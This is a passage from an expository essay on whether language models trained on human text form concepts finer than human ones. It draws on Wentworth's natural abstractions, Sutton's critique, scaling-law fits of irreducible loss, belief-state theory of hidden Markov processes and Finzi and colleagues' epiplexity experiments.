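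The extra computation makes the test harder to interpret. A model that writes 200 words of reasoning runs through its layers a few hundred more times before answering, which might help even if the reasoning is poor. A fairer comparison would have the direct method also write 200 words, containing no reasoning, before answering. The test should also use a base model, because post-training may have given an assistant steps that no person taught it.

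The test is also better evidence of where a model's ability comes from than of what is inside it. A network could use strange variables to predict each human step and still reach good conclusions because of those steps. Both sides would then be partly right, since the model's internal variables would be foreign to humans, but the part of its thinking that solves problems would use human concepts.

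### Why some researchers expect human-like minds

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that the minds anyone is likely to build occupy a much smaller and less varied region than the full space of possible minds. He is replying to Yudkowsky, who has long argued that this space is huge and that humans occupy a tiny corner of it, so an AI could turn out to be almost anything. A reader's summary of the post explains Pope's view by comparing minds to real data, most of which fills only a small part of the space it could fill. For example, nearly all the ways to color the pixels of a photograph look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like real photographs. Pope expects AI systems to land near us because they learn by processes fairly like ours and mostly from text that humans wrote.

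This is a reason to doubt that a model's concepts will be random with respect to ours, but a weaker reason to expect them to be as coarse as ours. Someone who studied nothing but human writing for ten thousand years might have a recognizably human mind and still make distinctions that nobody else makes. Pope also doesn't claim that such systems will stay below human ability on every task. He objects to defining superintelligence as beating all humans at all tasks, because a system could transform the world while having weaknesses.

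Pope and Nora Belrose later wrote *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic. Whether models share our concepts doesn't settle that dispute, because people share nearly all of each other's concepts and some people are still dangerous to the rest.

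Human text may also be a less stable anchor because models can change the concepts people use. Kulveit and Hadshar note that more and more of the text models learn from mentions GPT or comes from it. In one of their examples, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many people learn it from their chats, it spreads to papers and blogs, and the next round of training reinforces whatever computation produced it. Kulveit and Hadshar also suggest that wide use of GPT in schools could lead people to converge on roughly the same concepts. If so, people and models might come to share concepts partly because people's concepts have changed. A comparison made years later could then find only human concepts in a model, without showing that people had learned some of them from models.

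John Wentworth expects shared concepts for a reason that doesn't depend on human text. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he imagines a model of a forest that simulates every molecule. It could predict anything about the forest, but no simple part of it would correspond to "tree", so someone would still have to work out which collections of molecules count as trees. Predictive power alone therefore doesn't give a model human concepts. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often have a single neuron, or a single direction in their activity, that responds to trees.

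Wentworth's explanation is that real networks have limited capacity. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree have no detectable effect on anything far away, because noise in between wipes out the signal. A system that can't track everything does best to keep only a summary of what matters at a distance. Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions, and "tree" is one of them. The molecular simulation doesn't need them because it tracks every detail. On this account, a lower-level model replaces the human-level one only when a system has enough capacity to track the details, and Wentworth didn't expect real systems to come anywhere near that capacity soon.

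He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values, and about a 10% chance that this would lead to aligned AI without special effort. He later said he was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the category of trees does. Nearly everyone he had talked to about the post, he said, had missed this distinction.

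One commenter agreed with much of this but thought that natural abstractions depend on the learner as well as on the world. Brains favor patterns that recur, that stay close together in space and time, and that consist of smaller patterns, and image networks do so to a lesser extent. This is why neither has a concept for "head or thumb but not any other body part", though a mind could form one. Learners with other tendencies could form other concepts from the same world. The orbit experiments in the first section fit this view, since the network learned different internal variables for the same planets when the researchers changed how it received the data.

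Wentworth's argument also allows for concepts finer than human ones but coarser than molecules. It implies that a predictor with limited capacity will use summaries of what matters at a distance, but people may not have found all of those summaries. The markings on the gardener's flowers affect where the bees go, which plants set seed and what comes up the next spring. By Wentworth's standard they belong in a good summary of the plant, yet nobody in the story has a word for them. If the argument is right, models should agree with people about trees, because people have had a very long time to find the right summary. It gives much less reason to expect agreement in a young science.

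The same commenter suggested a simpler way to give a model the concept of "human values" as people use the term, which is to include human language in its training. The model would then build the concept in order to handle the phrase. The commenter thought the result would be a mess of contradictions, because people use the phrase inconsistently, but the argument also applies to clearer words. As long as people write "tree", "ill" and "the yellow ones", a good predictor needs something from which it can work out when they will. This is the firmest part of the anchoring view. It gives us strong reason to expect a model to keep human concepts, but no reason to expect it to learn only those.

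### Sutton's complaint

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, criticizes language models for knowing only what people say, and his may be the bluntest statement of that view. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that mimicking people is different from modelling the world, since it is the people who have the model. He says language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say", but he thinks they can't predict what will happen.

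Patel objected that a system would have to build a model of the world to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text, and that next-token prediction consists of predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not a prediction of what the world will do in response. A chatbot will answer if you ask it how a user will reply, but if the user does something else, Sutton says the model isn't surprised in any meaningful sense, because it doesn't change.

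This description fits a finished model, whose weights stay fixed while people use it, better than it fits training. During training, a surprising token does change the weights, and if that token is a seed count or a barometer reading, it records something that happened. Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is sharpest for opinions and advice, which are often never tested, and less clear when people report events.

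His stronger argument is that learning means trying things and seeing what happens. A model trained on the diary can't cover a flower with a net to find out whether it needs the bees. If the notes don't distinguish between two explanations, the model can't run an experiment that would. This limits which finer variables a text predictor can find, even when they would improve its predictions.

If Sutton is right, the anchoring view is right too, at least for base models. A system that learned only what people would say would develop the variables that govern what people say. Anthropic counts on something like this when it expects Claude to reason in human concepts, while Sutton considers it a dead end. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that AI methods built on human knowledge lose out to methods that rely on more computation. He told Patel that language models partly fit the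 second group because they use enormous amounts of computation, but that they also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Critics had expected a plateau for similar reasons. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote that language models work on "fossilized" outputs of human language. It also describes skeptics who expected models to approximate existing human knowledge ever more closely but not leap beyond it. The essay responds that large-scale prediction produces abilities nobody designed, and that reinforcement learning was already taking models past pure prediction of internet text. The second response concerns post-training, so it leaves open what prediction of human text would do by itself.

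In an example from the same essay, researchers at Princeton wanted to stop the plasma in a fusion reactor from tearing loose from its magnetic field. They trained one network on experimental data to predict the plasma's pressure and the risk of a tear, then used its predictions to train a second network to control the magnets. According to The New Atlantis, the system modelled the plasma more faithfully than earlier simulations based on formal physics, although nobody had programmed any physics into it. The first network was a predictor, like a language model, but it learned from measurements rather than human descriptions of plasma. So if something limits language models to human concepts, it is their human-written training text rather than prediction itself. Some text, such as a diary with barometer readings, contains both measurements and human descriptions.

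## How much a finer variable lowers the loss

We can calculate how much a finer variable would improve a model's predictions. Let C be the coarse variable that people use, such as whether a patient at the clinic is ill, let F be a finer variable that also separates diseases A and B, and let Y be the next token. Suppose a predictor could work out either C or F from the text so far.

The lowest average loss that a predictor can reach using only C is the entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the next token that remains for someone who knows C. For a predictor that uses F, it is H(Y | F). Since F determines C, this is the same as H(Y | F, C), so switching from C to F lowers the loss by

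H(Y | C) − H(Y | F, C) = I(Y; F | C).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information F adds about the next token once C is known. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when F adds none, as when doctors write the same things about both diseases.

In practice, C has to stand for everything the predictor already uses. If the notes give the patient's temperature an hour earlier, F can lower the loss only through what it adds to that reading. Likewise, in the orbit experiments, the concept of force could lower the loss only through what it added to Kepler's ellipses.

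### A worked example

Suppose a human category lumps together two equally common kinds of patient. At a certain point in the notes, the next word is "fever" with probability 0.9 for one kind and 0.5 for the other. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving "fever" 0.7, and its average loss is

−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611 nats.

A model that can tell the two kinds apart has an average loss of 0.325 nats on the first and 0.693 on the second, or 0.509 overall. The finer variable therefore lowers the loss by about 0.10 nats.

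This assumes that the earlier notes are enough to identify the kind of patient with certainty. If a guess based on the notes is right only three times in four, the model should assign a probability of 0.8 when the guess is the first kind and 0.6 when it is the second. The reduction in loss then falls to 0.024 nats, about a quarter of what it was.

If a token like this comes up once in a million tokens, the full saving of 0.10 nats averages one ten-millionth of a nat per token. Over a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that still adds up to about 1.5 million nats, or 2.2 million bits.

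### Which figure governs learning

The total matters most when the goal is a program that stores the whole training set in as few bits as possible, counting the program's own length. Including the variable saves space if describing it takes fewer than 2.2 million bits, the size of about 140,000 weights at 16 bits each. A rule for telling two kinds of patient apart presumably needs far fewer. By this standard, almost any real regularity in 15 trillion tokens is worth learning.

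A network has a fixed number of weights, and those it uses for one thing may not be available for another. Doubling the training set doubles the total reduction in loss from every variable, so it doesn't change which ones are worth representing. When capacity is short, that depends on how much each variable lowers the average loss per token relative to the capacity it takes up.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack. They mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. When the biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. They found similar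 thresholds when models had to learn a rule for calculating the slope of a line through two points. Larger models needed a smaller share.

These findings mean we can't infer from the number of examples alone that a model will learn something. The "fever" token would appear 15 million times in training, but a small model might still lower its loss more by using its weights for something else. However, the split between two kinds of patient is a single distinction, while the biographies contained 1.6 million unrelated facts. The split should need much less space, so the threshold for learning it may be much lower.

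Noise in the gradients is a separate obstacle. If the training program processes four million tokens at a time, this variable will help on about four of them. Their effect on the weights is mixed with that of all the others, and some will push the weights the wrong way, because one in ten patients of the first kind has no fever at that point. Their consistent effect emerges only over many batches. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that, under plain gradient descent, the gradient signal for a skill is proportional to how often the skill is needed in the data, and the time needed to learn it is inversely proportional to that frequency. The paper notes that this relation doesn't carry over to other optimizers, and developers of language models mostly use ones that rescale the step for each weight.

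So the average reduction in loss per token is the better guide for a model short of capacity, and the total reduction matters more as capacity grows. The reduction of 0.10 nats where the variable applies means little until we know how often it applies.

### Learning in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why the loss falls smoothly as models grow by supposing that models learn separate pieces, called quanta, some of which apply more often than others. A quantum might be a fact or a rule for continuing a numbered list, and a model either has it or lacks it. In the simplest version of the theory, every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies, but the kth most common one applies with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), for some constant α. The loss of a model that has learned the n most common quanta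 then exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^−α. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, this excess also follows a power law in the size of the model.

The first test used an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least common. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, even though the loss on each one dropped suddenly.

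The evidence from real language models was weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one, so each token would have to depend on many quanta. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by how they affected the weights of the smallest Pythia model, hoping that each group would correspond to one skill. On a logarithmic plot, group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

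The order in which a model learns skills may depend on more than their frequency. In the "Domino" model from *Physics of Skill Learning*, skills are learned one after another, and learning n of them takes time proportional to n. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A model would plausibly need some concept of illness before it could distinguish two kinds of ill patient, however often the difference mattered. If so, models would often learn human concepts before finer ones.

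The smooth fall of the loss is poor evidence about what models are learning, including whether they are learning ever rarer patterns. The blog post *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes scaling laws to the increasingly rare features found in natural data, and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) describes scaling as pushing a frontier deeper into a long tail of patterns. But power laws can also arise without such a tail. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The loss followed a power law even though nothing in the data did.

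### Irreducible loss

How much reward remains for variables that models have not yet found? Researchers often estimate this with a formula that DeepMind used in 2022 for its Chinchilla models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the losses of many trained models. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave E, the irreducible loss. In theory, E is the entropy of the next token given the text before it.

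Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and estimated E at 1.82 nats per token. With their other constants, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07, or about 1.97. Because E is an extrapolation to infinite size and data, and depends heavily on how researchers estimate it, the remaining gap of 0.15 nats doesn't establish that such a model has little left to learn.

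For example, Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer networks gave an estimated floor of 2.80 with 100 tokens of context and 3.18 with 50. Leaving the floor, E, out of the formula also changes the rest of the fit. For the Pythia models, it almost halves the exponent for model size. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured without a floor, halving the loss takes a model about 4,200 times as large. If the exponent is nearly twice that, halving the reducible part of the loss, the part above the floor, takes a model around a hundred times as large.

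The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same experiments on program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a large floor, while the newer Farseer formula gave one close to zero. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that many studies increase the number of tokens in fixed proportion to the number of weights. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the two, so small errors in the measured losses can cause large errors in the fitted constants.

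*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that the reducible loss of a calibrated model equals I(Y; X | q), where X is the whole text so far and q is the model's own prediction. This is the formula from the start of the section, with X in place of F and q in place of C. A variable computed from the text can't contain more information than the text itself, so all the undiscovered variables together could lower the loss by at most this amount.

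Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used web text from August 2026 to estimate the floor at 0.317 nats per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The fit alone allowed values up to 0.352, but they cut the range off at 0.334 because one base model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had already reached that loss. That model's reducible loss could therefore be between 0 and 0.074 nats per byte. The best estimate is about 0.016, or 0.077 nats per token at 4.7 bytes per token. That would leave room for about 760,000 variables that each lower the loss as much as the split between the two kinds of patient, if their effects didn't overlap.

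The same experiments suggest that chance affects which structure a model finds. Three models with 9.7 billion weights each, trained identically except for their random seeds, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Averaging their log probabilities lowered the loss to 0.435, which could not have happened if all three had made the same predictions. Some of the gain may come from random errors cancelling out, and some from structure that one run found and another missed.

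Even if we knew E exactly, we would not know how much structure remains to be learned. Learning a theory that explains a rare disease may lower the loss less than learning a convention about where to put commas, because the loss measures how well the model predicts, not how rich the underlying idea is. A network may also be unable to learn some structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a short program whose output looks random to anyone without its secret starting value. A network trained on that output would level off at a high loss, and a fitted floor would count the output as random even though a simple rule produces it.

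### Longer texts and the floor

Irreducible loss also depends on how much text the predictor can see. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore divides this loss into a part that more context could remove and a part that would remain. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss per character changes with the length of the preceding text. On general web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off, but on poems it seemed to reach a plateau. When they trained a model themselves, its predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving much, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

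One possible explanation is that a text has latent variables that stay the same throughout, such as its subject or its author's habits, and each new sentence makes them easier to infer. Scheibner and colleagues discuss a simple version in which one hidden variable governs the whole text. They point out that it can explain the curves only if the text would be very predictable to someone who knew the variable, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) develops a related idea and derives the slow decline from a reader gradually inferring the grammar that produced the text.

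If latent variables explain the slow decline, a model that reads 10,000 characters lowers its loss by drawing distinctions that wouldn't help a model that reads only 100. But the decline doesn't show that these distinctions are finer than human ones. In Scheibner and colleagues' data, about half of the decline in uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty, and some of these may be names or phrases repeated from earlier in the document.

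*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) connects this decline to the amount of training data. It measures how quickly uncertainty about the next token declines as the context gets longer and how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, then uses these two rates to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. Weaker correlations take more examples to detect, so a model trained on more data can use text from further back.

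### Gwern Branwen's argument

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that the last reductions in loss require the deepest abilities. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5, and learning words and which ones appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, even important abilities lower the loss only slightly.

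One of Gwern's examples is a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that guesses evenly between "he" and "she" loses one bit. The full sentence has 73 characters, so this is only 0.014 bits per character, and most sentences don't require this skill. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss on average. Gwern took human performance to be about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that a model would need logic, common sense and an understanding of other minds to close the remaining gap.

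The loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base converts to 0.48 bits per byte. This figure and the human estimate come from different texts, and the model could see more context than people usually get in such tests, so the comparison doesn't establish that it predicts better than people. But base models have gone below the number Gwern chose, and the argument about which abilities lower the loss to that number doesn't cover what would lower it further. Gwern's examples are abilities that people have. Further reductions might come from concepts that people lack, or from knowing more names, dates and standard phrases than any person could.

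In a section on reasons for doubt, Gwern raised the possibility that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever moving on to anything deeper. The average loss can't show whether this is happening. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that averaging over all tokens hides changes on individual ones, so the same small reduction could come from learning a better theory of a disease or a list of football results. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* considers a worse case, in which most of the abilities people care about depend on a final reduction in loss too small for an ordinary test set to detect.

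Facts have an advantage in this competition because a single fact can lower the loss a lot. A fact that raises the probability of the right word from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss on that word by 2.2 nats, about 22 times as much as separating the two kinds of patient does. It therefore lowers the average loss as much as that distinction does, even if it comes up only once in 22 million tokens.

Gwern answers that memorizing takes up too much space. A network can store thousands of sums in less space than it needs to learn to add, but it can't store every sum on the internet, so with enough data it does better by learning to add. By the same reasoning, a network is more likely to learn a finer variable if it affects many different words. If the two kinds of patient also differ in which drugs they receive, how long they stay in hospital and what their relatives report, distinguishing them improves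 predictions about all of these, whereas knowing the name of a small town's mayor helps only in text about the mayor.

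## Why the best predictor can hold more structure than the process it predicts

A finer variable lowers the loss only to the extent that the earlier text reveals it, and most texts reveal their hidden causes gradually. A good predictor therefore has to track how likely each possible hidden cause is and update those probabilities with every token. This can take much more internal structure than the process that produced the text has, even when that process is very simple.

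### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process with a fixed set of states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to its next state, possibly the same one. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) uses T(x)ᵢⱼ for the probability that a process in state i emits the symbol x and moves to state j.

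The observer's belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. If b(i) is the current probability of state i and the next symbol is x, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state j:

new b(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × T(x)ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ b(i) × T(x)ᵢₖ.

The numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways of emitting x and ending in state j. The denominator is the total probability of x, so the same calculation predicts the next symbol.

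The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues often use an example called the simple nonunifilar source. It has two states, A and B. From A it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, half the time it emits a 1 and stays in B, and the other half it emits a 0 and moves to A.

Suppose the observer has just seen a 0. Only a move from B to A produces a 0, so the source must now be in A, and the probability of B is 0. The next symbol is certain to be a 1, after which A and B are equally likely. If another 1 follows, the source could have produced it in three ways: by staying in A, moving from A to B, or staying in B, each with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Two of the three end in B, so the probability of B is now 2/3. After a third 1 it is 3/4, and after n consecutive 1s it is n/(n + 1).

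The probability that the next symbol is a 0 is half the probability that the source is in state B. This probability rises from 0 to 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on towards 1/2, and never takes the same value twice. The best predictor therefore has to distinguish infinitely many situations, although the source has only two states.

"Nonunifilar" means that the same symbol can lead to either state, as happens in A. In a unifilar source, the current state and the symbol together determine the next state, so an observer who learns the state never loses track of it. Travers and Crutchfield give the example of a two-state source that emits 1s only in blocks of even length. Once the observer has seen a 0, whether the number of 1s since then is odd or even determines the state, so the predictor needs only two belief states from then on. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that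 any unifilar version of the simple nonunifilar source needs infinitely many states.

A and B are equally common, so recording the state of the source takes 1 bit. Recording the best predictor's state takes about 2.71 bits on average, according to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). The loss barely rewards most of this extra memory, however, as we can see by calculating the average loss of predictors that distinguish more and more situations:

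| What the predictor knows | Average loss (nats per symbol) |
|---|---|
| Only how common each symbol is | 0.562 |
| Whether the last symbol was a 0 | 0.477 |
| Whether there have been no 1s, one 1 or more since the last 0 | 0.471 |
| The exact number of 1s since the last 0 | 0.470 |
| The true hidden state, which no observer can see | 0.347 |

A predictor with three internal states comes within about 0.0015 nats of one with infinitely many.

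### Fractal sets of beliefs

With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The best-known example is Mess3, a symmetric three-state process. Each new symbol shifts the belief towards one of the corners, following a rule specific to that symbol. Repeating these shifts produces a pattern like the Sierpinski triangle, in which three smaller copies of the whole each contain three smaller copies, and so on. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes the set of beliefs for Mess3 as uncountable, so no list, however long, could include them all. Recent symbols determine which large copy the belief falls in, and older symbols determine its position within that copy.

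Other processes share this property with Mess3. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) describes a two-state process for which the best predictor's beliefs form a Cantor set, a fractal set of points on a line. It also notes that a process with finitely many hidden states generically leads to infinitely many beliefs. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, likewise say that processes requiring infinitely many predictive states are more typical than those requiring finitely many.

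Marzen and Crutchfield worked out how well a predictor can do with limited memory. They divided the triangle into small boxes and treated all the beliefs in a box as one. For small boxes, the predictive information this loses shrinks at least in proportion to the width of a box, while the number of boxes grows at a rate set by the fractal's dimension. One of their three-state examples has a dimension of about 1.8, so halving the lost information takes at most about 3.5 times as many boxes. They also fitted models of different sizes to output from the simple nonunifilar source, and the average number of states that the data supported grew only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is probably because each extra state removes most of the remaining excess loss, as the table shows, so it takes many times as much data to show that another is worth adding.

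### Beliefs about human variables

These examples show that a predictor can need more internal states than the process it predicts. They don't show that it needs a finer variable in the sense defined in the first section, because the predictor's belief doesn't determine the hidden state. After two 1s, the best predictor gives B a probability of 2/3, but the source is in either A or B, and someone who could see the actual state would predict better. The predictor's infinitely many possible beliefs are all degrees of confidence about a variable with two values.

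Suppose A and B are two moods of a writer, calm and angry. A model that predicts the writing may have to distinguish a 2/3 chance of anger from a 3/4 chance, but it is still estimating anger, as any reader might do less precisely. If twenty such yes-or-no facts about a writer depend on each other, a full belief state may need a separate probability for nearly every one of their million or so combinations. Nobody could keep track of all these probabilities, and some of the dependencies might surprise a psychologist, but the belief is still about human variables.

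The theory doesn't specify what the hidden states are. In the notes on the new disease, the process that produces the text includes an illness that no doctor has a concept of, so a belief about the hidden states of that process is partly a belief about the illness. The number of belief states can't determine whether a predictor's variables go beyond human ones, because that depends on what produced the text. The experiments in the next section show that trained transformers can encode belief states, but the same question arises there about what the beliefs concern.

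### Epiplexity

Belief states describe what an ideal predictor needs, however long it takes to compute its predictions. Finzi and colleagues study predictors with limited computation, and argue that fitting a model to data can do more than copy the process that generated the data. The simple mathematical argument against this is that no model can have a lower expected loss than one that uses the generator's true probabilities. This seems to imply that a simple generator needs only a simple model, and that a model trained on human writing can't surpass the people who wrote it.

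Their answer, like Yudkowsky's, is that a text can be easier to produce than to predict. Suppose a generator picks a hidden value z at random and then writes a text x that depends on z. It needs only one z per text. To find the probability of x, a predictor has to add up p(x | z) × p(z) over every possible z. If there are too many values to try, the predictor needs a method that takes less computation, such as working out from x which values are plausible. The generator contains no such method because it never has to infer z from x.

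To measure how much structure a predictor needs, Finzi and colleagues start from all programs that can both generate data and calculate its probability within a time limit T. For a dataset X, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to store the data with its help. The previous section used the same accounting to ask whether the split between two kinds of patient would pay for the space it takes up. They call the length of the winning program the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second term its time-bounded entropy. A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can, and about a million bits of entropy. A string that just alternates between 0 and 1 has very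 little of either.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The quick method adds up the gap between the loss on each token during training and the final loss. If the gap averages 0.1 bits per token over a billion tokens, the estimate is 100 million bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to transfer what the first has learned. Its estimates are typically several times lower, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

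In their measurements, internet text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. For larger amounts of text, they derive a formula from the Chinchilla scaling law. With their constants, a trillion tokens contain at most about 11 gigabytes of learnable structure, or around 3% of the total information.

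This figure includes everything a model has to learn, from spelling to the names of mayors, so it doesn't measure how much of the structure is new to people. Finzi and colleagues also stress that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any given task, because a model may learn a lot of structure that the task doesn't use. In one case they report, however, a method that favored training data with fast-falling loss raised both estimated epiplexity and scores on later tests.

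### Inferring hidden inputs

Two of their experiments show a model learning inferences that the generator never makes. The first uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. One of these, Rule 30, is known for output that looks random.

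The researchers started with random rows of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. They removed the first h cells of each starting row, with h from 0 to 5, and trained a transformer to predict the final row from the remaining cells. To produce this data, a program only has to apply the rule and delete h cells. But the model has to predict the final row without knowing which of 2ʰ possible starting rows produced it, though each cell of the final row that it sees may rule some out.

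The loss fell to h bits per row, the lowest possible, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h. The estimated epiplexity also grew with h. We would expect the exponential growth in computation if the network learned to run the rule on every possible starting row and drop those that didn't fit the output so far. The list of remaining starting rows is in effect a belief state, and keeping it up to date is much harder than applying the rule once.

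In the second experiment, the inference took little compute. The generator produced sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, choosing each symbol with probabilities that depended only on the previous symbol. It drew a new random table of these probabilities for every sequence. The model was given the table with the entries for h of the symbols missing, followed by the sequence.

Suppose the row for the symbol C is missing, and C has appeared ten times, followed by F six times. The model should expect F fairly strongly after the next C. The generator never estimates probabilities from past symbols like this, since it looks them up in the full table. When only some rows were missing, the trained model reached the lowest loss that looking up and estimating can achieve together. It learned to look up probabilities first and to estimate the missing ones later. Its estimated epiplexity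 was higher than when all the rows were present or all were missing, because in those cases one method was enough.

These results show that a model trained only to predict can acquire methods that the source of its data lacks. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best time-limited model can be than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved this. In both experiments, however, the hidden variables, some deleted cells and some rows of a table, belonged to the generator. The model became good at inferring them, and prediction didn't require finer ones. If the generators are human writers, the equivalent is a model that becomes extraordinarily good at inferring what writers know and intend.

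The order of information also affects how much a model has to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the final position from the moves is straightforward. When the position comes first, the model has to predict moves that lead to it, much as it has to predict the factors in Yudkowsky's lists of products. Given enough computation, the position-first format produced higher loss but also higher epiplexity.

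The researchers then fine-tuned models from both groups on two new tasks. Both groups did about equally well at finding the best moves in difficult puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were much better at judging which side was ahead. A model with a higher loss can therefore have a richer understanding, if the text makes it work backwards from results to causes. Chess players routinely judge which side is ahead, however.

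### Emergent patterns are coarser

Finzi and colleagues also argue from patterns that emerge when a simple rule runs for a long time. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, a small pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict where an undisturbed glider will be after 400 steps without calculating the steps between. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rule, but one with less time has to learn about gliders, other common patterns and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer description than the rule itself.

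The researchers showed how much depends on the rule by training models to predict rows of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the models soon predicted its output perfectly. They made no progress on rule 30. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The loss on this rule kept falling slowly as the models used more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

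They then compared two kinds of model on rule 54 over 64 steps. One predicted the final row directly. The other also wrote out every fourth row along the way, which takes more computation but makes each prediction easier. At first the direct models described the data more compactly, and their epiplexity grew as they received more computation. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. From the loss and estimated description lengths, the researchers infer that the direct models had been learning more and more emergent patterns, while the step-by-step models had enough computation to learn the short rule and apply it repeatedly. They can't identify the patterns from these measurements.

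This is evidence that a limited predictor can need concepts that appear nowhere in the generator's rule. But those concepts are coarser than the cells, because the full row of cells determines which moving patterns it contains, while a list of patterns needn't determine every cell. The model that tracked the finest variables had the shortest description. Similarly, in Wentworth's forest, a system that can't track every molecule does better by tracking trees.

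The researchers' experiment with the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, also favored coarse variables. The system is so sensitive to its starting point that giving the model that point did not improve its predictions of states far in the future. The model still learned which states are common in the long run, a distribution shaped like a butterfly.

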